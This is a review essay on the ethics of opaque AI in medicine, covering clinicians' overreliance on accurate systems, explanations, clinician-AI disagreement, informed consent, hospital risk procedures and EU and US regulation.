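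The opposite problem appears in an experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from AI. According to Buijsman, recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less. Experience improved performance with the weaker system but reduced it with the stronger one, and reduced it most with a third system that was always right. Buijsman reports results only for recruiters who had AI, so these figures don't show whether they would have done better alone.

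Neither study is clinical, and a physician deciding on a biopsy has different training and much more at stake than someone judging hotel reviews. But both studies make it harder to assume that a hospital will get better decisions by buying a more accurate system. In another experiment that Buijsman cites, Yin and colleagues found that laypeople agreed with a system 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent when told it was 60 per cent accurate. If physicians behave similarly, evidence of reliability could justify their beliefs, as CR holds, without much affecting how far they rely on the system.

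Buijsman concedes that current explanations often don't solve the problem. In several studies, including one on prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues, showing people which features had influenced an output did little or nothing to improve their decisions. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. The radiologists who diagnosed lung lesions more accurately with heatmaps are an exception.

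Buijsman responds that people in the unsuccessful studies also got no better at predicting the systems' behaviour, so the explanations had not made the systems understandable. That is plausible, but his claim is harder to test if he can dismiss every explanation that fails as not a real explanation. His better evidence comes from studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easier to check reduced overreliance and improved performance. In another study, by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it when its accuracy dropped.

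### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Explanations could also help people correct a decision after it is made. Buijsman points out that someone may accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but only if she knows what the reasoning was. This also answers part of the double-standard argument, because colleagues can judge whether a physician's stated reasons are good ones, even if her account of her reasoning may be imperfect.

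Buijsman is less confident that explanations would help developers repair a system. Even if they knew why it had failed, they could do little except retrain it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have had some success in finding and changing the parts of a network that produce particular behaviour, but such changes can have unintended effects. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, concern for results is no reason to replace it with a less accurate system that people can explain.

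He concludes that people need to be able to explain the final decision, but can use opaque AI as long as its output is not too close to that decision. In one of his examples, an AI system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for a patient who may have sepsis. The clinicians then make the diagnosis from tests they understand, and can explain it without mentioning the AI. In another, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system assessed each patient independently. If either suspected cancer, the patient had further tests. This arrangement found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists and saved a good deal of work.

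Under the screening rule, the radiologist in Lang and colleagues' example could not have deferred to the AI, because his own suspicion would have been enough to send the patient for more tests. But the rule still allows some unexplained decisions. If only the AI flags a woman, she must return to hospital, and perhaps nobody can tell her why. Buijsman acknowledges that false alarms can have very serious consequences, but he judges the arrangement acceptable because the AI does not make the final diagnosis.

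Buijsman disagrees with Durán and Jongsma less than it first seems. He groups them with those who think sufficient reliability justifies using opaque AI, but he says he takes no position on whether justified belief requires an explanation. Durán and Jongsma had already denied that a reliable result is enough to justify treatment. They had also set aside the danger that reliable systems might distort experts' decisions, which is the subject of Buijsman's studies.

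### When the physician and the system disagree

Jongsma has since written about the situation the radiologist faced. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A fictional AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment because the drugs could cause bleeding.

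Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule for settling such disagreements. If Dr Parker always deferred to PE-TER, she might ignore the patient's worries about bleeding or what she had learned from examining the patient. If she always overruled it, the hospital would lose its benefit. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose asking a second physician whenever a diagnostic system contradicts the first. Pozzi and colleagues object that this could delay urgent treatment and add a third opinion without resolving the disagreement. It would also miss cases where the physician and the system agree but are both wrong.

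They suggest that the disagreement should prompt Dr Parker to reconsider. She might gather more evidence or choose a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. This is sensible advice, but a compromise is not necessarily safer than either original plan. The short course could still cause bleeding in a patient who needed no drugs. Dr Parker would have to justify it on medical grounds, rather than by pointing out that it lies between the two recommendations.

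To do that, Dr Parker needs to know why she and PE-TER disagree. Pozzi and colleagues distinguish disagreements about evidence, about how much weight to give it, and about values such as which risks are acceptable. A good track record doesn't show which kind of disagreement this is. Dr Parker could read a list of the information PE-TER received without understanding the network. The list would show whether that information included the earlier bleeding, but not how much weight PE-TER gave it. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes harder to tell as a system uses more kinds of evidence.

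In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose that systems show some of these limits. They recommend treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, without assuming that either side has made an error. A system could also warn physicians when a recommendation depends on information it lacks, such as the patient's own account of the illness. If PE-TER displayed such a warning, Dr Parker could cite it to a colleague or the patient's family as a reason to depart from its advice. If PE-TER had all the relevant information and still recommended the full dose, she would have to decide how far to trust its record over her own judgement, as the radiologist did.

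## Can patients give informed consent to advice nobody can explain?

Dr Parker normally needs her patient's informed consent to any treatment she recommends for the blood clot. The patient must be capable of making the decision, understand what the treatment involves, including its risks and the alternatives, and agree without pressure. The patient isn't expected to understand pharmacology, but ethicists disagree about whether the patient must be able to find out why an AI system recommended this treatment in this case.

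### Choice without explanation

Some ethicists worry that AI will bring back paternalism, with the system instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient. For example, it might rank treatments by how long they extend life when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma agree that this would be serious if the system suggested only one treatment and the patient had no say. But they blame the lack of choice rather than the system's opacity. A fully transparent system that offered a single treatment would restrict the patient just as much.

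They therefore want systems to rank several suitable treatments, and the system or the physician to provide information about risks and side effects. The physician should explain what each treatment would mean for the patient and discuss which, if any, fits the patient's values, but she does not have to explain the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma do not say exactly what patients and physicians need to know for this conversation.

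Offering several treatments solves only part of the problem. Patients may assume that the first treatment on the list is medically the best, and they can't choose one that the system left out unless the physician thinks of it.

### Values inside a ranking

Véliz and colleagues object that a black box can hide value judgements. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient and clinician cannot question the basis for the recommendation, and they may be unable to tell whether it reflects a view about how much pain is tolerable, how much a longer life is worth or how important it is to keep the body intact. Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine both autonomy and informed consent.

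Suppose a system compares two cancer treatments by multiplying each one's expected months of survival by a quality-of-life score from 0 (no better than death) to 1 (full health).

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival | 30 months | 24 months |
| Quality of life | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Quality-weighted months | 18 | 19.2 |

A system that ranks by survival puts A first, and one that ranks by quality-weighted months puts B first. Both could make the same accurate predictions, so no test of accuracy would show which ranking is right for a patient. A small change in a patient's ratings could also reverse the second ranking. If she rated life on treatment A at 0.65 instead of 0.6, A would come out ahead with 19.5 quality-weighted months. Another patient might prefer A because she hopes to attend a wedding in 26 months, even though average survival doesn't guarantee that she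 will live that long.

Neither patient needs to know how the network works, but each needs to know what the ranking is designed to maximise, where the quality scores came from, and what survival and side effects to expect from each treatment. She can then ignore the ranking and make her own. This supports Durán and Jongsma, but only if the system shows its estimates separately. If it displays only "B, then A", the physician can look up average survival in published trials but can't tell the patient what the system predicted for her.

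Sometimes even the developers can't easily say what values a system contains. They might train it to copy the past recommendations of oncologists, who may have favoured longer survival without ever writing down a quality score. "Recommend what oncologists recommended" would then accurately describe the objective, but the patient would learn nothing from it about the trade-off. The developers could investigate without opening the black box, by entering invented patients who differ only in their expected side effects and noting when the ranking changes.

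Véliz and colleagues add that even a purely diagnostic system may contain a judgement about what counts as a healthy or normal body. If a system classes a child's short stature as a disorder, a ranked list of hormone treatments leaves open whether the child needs treatment at all. Durán and Jongsma want physicians to discuss that question too, but a family may not think to raise it if the diagnosis looks like a plain medical fact.

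### Disclosing the design

Ferrario proposes design publicity, an idea adapted from work by Michele Loi and colleagues. Developers would make some of these judgements public without revealing the system's inner workings. They would disclose its goals and overall performance, how they chose its training data, what kinds of errors it makes and how its outputs change as they retrain it.

Ferrario applies this to a system that sorts photographs of skin lesions into 757 disease classes. Its developers would disclose, for example, the range of lighting conditions and ethnic groups in the training photographs. Patients might also see how earlier versions had classified the same lesion. If three had classified a mole as benign and the latest classified it as malignant, a patient would have good reason to ask for a biopsy before agreeing to major surgery.

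Design publicity answers much of Véliz and colleagues' objection. In the cancer example, the patient would learn that the system ranks treatments by quality-weighted months. But a list of goals may not reveal how developers balanced them. Ferrario says the skin system should avoid both unnecessary treatment and missed disease. If it labels more doubtful moles malignant, it will miss fewer cancers but send more healthy people for treatment. A patient needs to know what threshold the developers chose for labelling a mole malignant.

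She also can't learn from design publicity why the system reached its conclusion about her. Suppose the system predicts that she would survive 20 months on treatment A, when most patients survive 30. The published information would show how accurate such predictions usually are, but not whether hers was low because of her tumour or because she lives near a factory that has since closed. A post hoc explanation might reveal the second reason, which she could then dispute.

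### Care that a physician cannot explain

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that black boxes would erode patient care even if their results were reliable. Chan starts from the American Medical Association's code of ethics, under which physicians should provide effective care and respect patients' dignity and autonomy. Chan's "Core Claim" is that physicians can't do so unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations.

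One reason is that a patient may refuse to believe an upsetting diagnosis, and a physician who can explain it has a better chance of persuading her to accept treatment. An explanation also treats her as someone entitled to understand what is happening to her. The other reason is that she may struggle to choose a treatment if nobody can tell her why the system recommends one option or how it estimated the chance of success. Chan accepts that a physician could still read a black box's list of options and describe their side effects. Without an explanation, the patient may also be less willing to persevere with an unpleasant treatment. Chan cites research in which patients were more likely to follow their treatment if their physicians answered all their questions.

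This research doesn't show that patients need an explanation of the algorithm. Physicians can answer many questions about a treatment without one. If a biopsy confirms the cancer that a system detected, the physician can use the biopsy to explain the diagnosis. She can also explain why chemotherapy causes nausea and what might relieve it. Chan's argument is strongest when the patient asks "Why this treatment for me?" and the only available answer is that the system is usually right.

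Chan allows two exceptions. Physicians may use a black box as a "co-pilot", as writers use a spellchecker, if they can independently confirm what it suggests. For example, a system might suggest a rare disease that the physician had overlooked but can then recognise. If the physician still disagrees with the system, Chan thinks she may follow her own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient decide. The other exception is for patients who have little to lose because ordinary medicine has failed them. Hospitals would need criteria like those for experimental therapies, and the patient would have to give informed consent.

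The second exception is a problem for Chan, because if a desperately ill patient can give informed consent to a black box's advice, then informed consent doesn't always require an explanation. The patient could know that nobody can explain the recommendation, know how often the system is wrong, and accept the risk. A healthier patient could understand the same facts. Chan could reply that the healthier patient has more to lose from poorer care. That would give the physician a reason not to offer the black box, but it doesn't show that the patient's consent would be invalid.

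### The comparison with lithium

Alex John London's comparison of AI with drugs also bears on consent, because medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Physicians prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, for example, although researchers can't fully explain how it works. London's argument suggests that if patients can consent to lithium, opacity alone is no reason to reject AI.

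Chan replies that a physician who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows the patient has unstable moods, and she can look up who took part in the trials and how many improved. With a black box, she may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. If she can find trials that support the treatment for the patient's illness, she is using the system as a co-pilot, which Chan permits. Chan's objection applies when no such trials exist and the system has inferred from other data that the treatment might work. Chan acknowledges that this ability to go beyond what physicians know is a large part of AI's appeal.

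Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. In reply to Chan, they say a clinician can compare her patient with the people in a black box's training data, much as she would with the participants in a drug trial. She could then see if the system had learned from few people of the patient's age or ethnicity, but she still wouldn't know which of the patient's characteristics had influenced the recommendation.

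A trial of the AI system itself would strengthen the comparison with lithium, but the patient would need the results for the treatment it recommends to her. Suppose a system recommends one of two drugs for depression, and 60 per cent of the patients who follow its advice recover. If it recommends each drug equally often, that average could combine an 80 per cent recovery rate for the first drug with 40 per cent for the second. A patient advised to take the second drug should be told the 40 per cent figure and how similar patients fare on other treatments. She would then know her chances without knowing why the drug might help her, much like a patient considering lithium.

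### A procedure for hospitals

Hospitals can't wait for ethicists to agree. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, offer them a procedure for introducing black boxes. It judges a system by the risks of using it and doesn't require the system to be interpretable. Their main example is Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would discuss an operation with patients in the weeks beforehand and seek their consent. The procedure has five steps:

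1. The hospital checks that there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system. The evidence can come from outside medicine, but the hospital should reject a system with little or no support.
2. It looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as incompatible equipment, biased data or missing regulatory approval, and tries to remove them.
3. It weighs the likely harms and benefits and classes the system as minimal, moderate or high risk.
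4. It matches the safeguards to the risk. A minimal-risk system can go straight into use with monitoring, while the others need approval from a research ethics committee, human oversight and further clinical studies.
5. It considers whether the system is worth the cost and whether patients must consent to its use.

In the third step, Allen and colleagues multiply the probability of each harm or benefit by its size and by the uncertainty of the estimate, which they define as one divided by confidence. This sensibly makes harms count for more when the evidence is poor, but it mistakenly does the same for benefits, so weaker evidence makes the system look better. For example, a benefit worth 10 points with a 50 per cent chance of occurring has an expected value of 5 at full confidence. If confidence falls to one half, uncertainty rises to 2 and the expected value doubles to 10. A cautious hospital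 would multiply benefits by confidence instead, which gives 2.5.

Allen and colleagues distinguish systems that deal directly with patients from those that do not. The hospital should offer the first kind as an option and tell patients how confident clinicians are in it. Patients can then agree to use it or ask for ordinary care. Allen and colleagues class the chatbot Consent-GPT as moderate risk. They recognise that it might persuade patients unduly, or miss signs that someone is under pressure or does not understand. The treating surgeon would review every patient's consent at first, and later perhaps only the difficult cases. These safeguards directly address understanding and pressure, which an explanation of the chatbot's network would hardly do.

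The distinction works less well for diagnosis. Allen and colleagues describe systems that are not patient-facing as administrative and say hospitals can introduce them without asking patients. A system that reads scans for a radiologist is not administrative, but the patient never deals with it, so she might never learn that it contributed to the decision not to offer her a biopsy. A better test of whether patients would want to know about a system would be whether its output could change their diagnosis or treatment.

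Allen and colleagues, like London, defend their indifference to interpretability by pointing out that doctors use statins and paracetamol without understanding how they work. Statins are a bad example, because researchers know that they block an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol. But Allen and colleagues are right that explaining how a system works doesn't show that using it is justified. A physician could explain that a system ranks treatments by survival, and the patient could still have good reason to reject the ranking.

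### What the law requires

European Union law gives most patients no specific right to an explanation of a medical AI system's advice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of the part AI played in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the right applies to them only if their use also appears in Annex III, as emergency patient triage does. Articles 13 and 14 do apply to high-risk medical devices, but they are meant to help the people using a system, such as hospital staff. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee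 the system and override it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for Annex I products until 2 August 2028, and systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, but only if those clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A black box will usually fail that test, but it can still reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Allen and colleagues describe how the FDA regulates AI devices according to their intended use and risk, and requires developers of high-risk systems to show that they are safe and effective.
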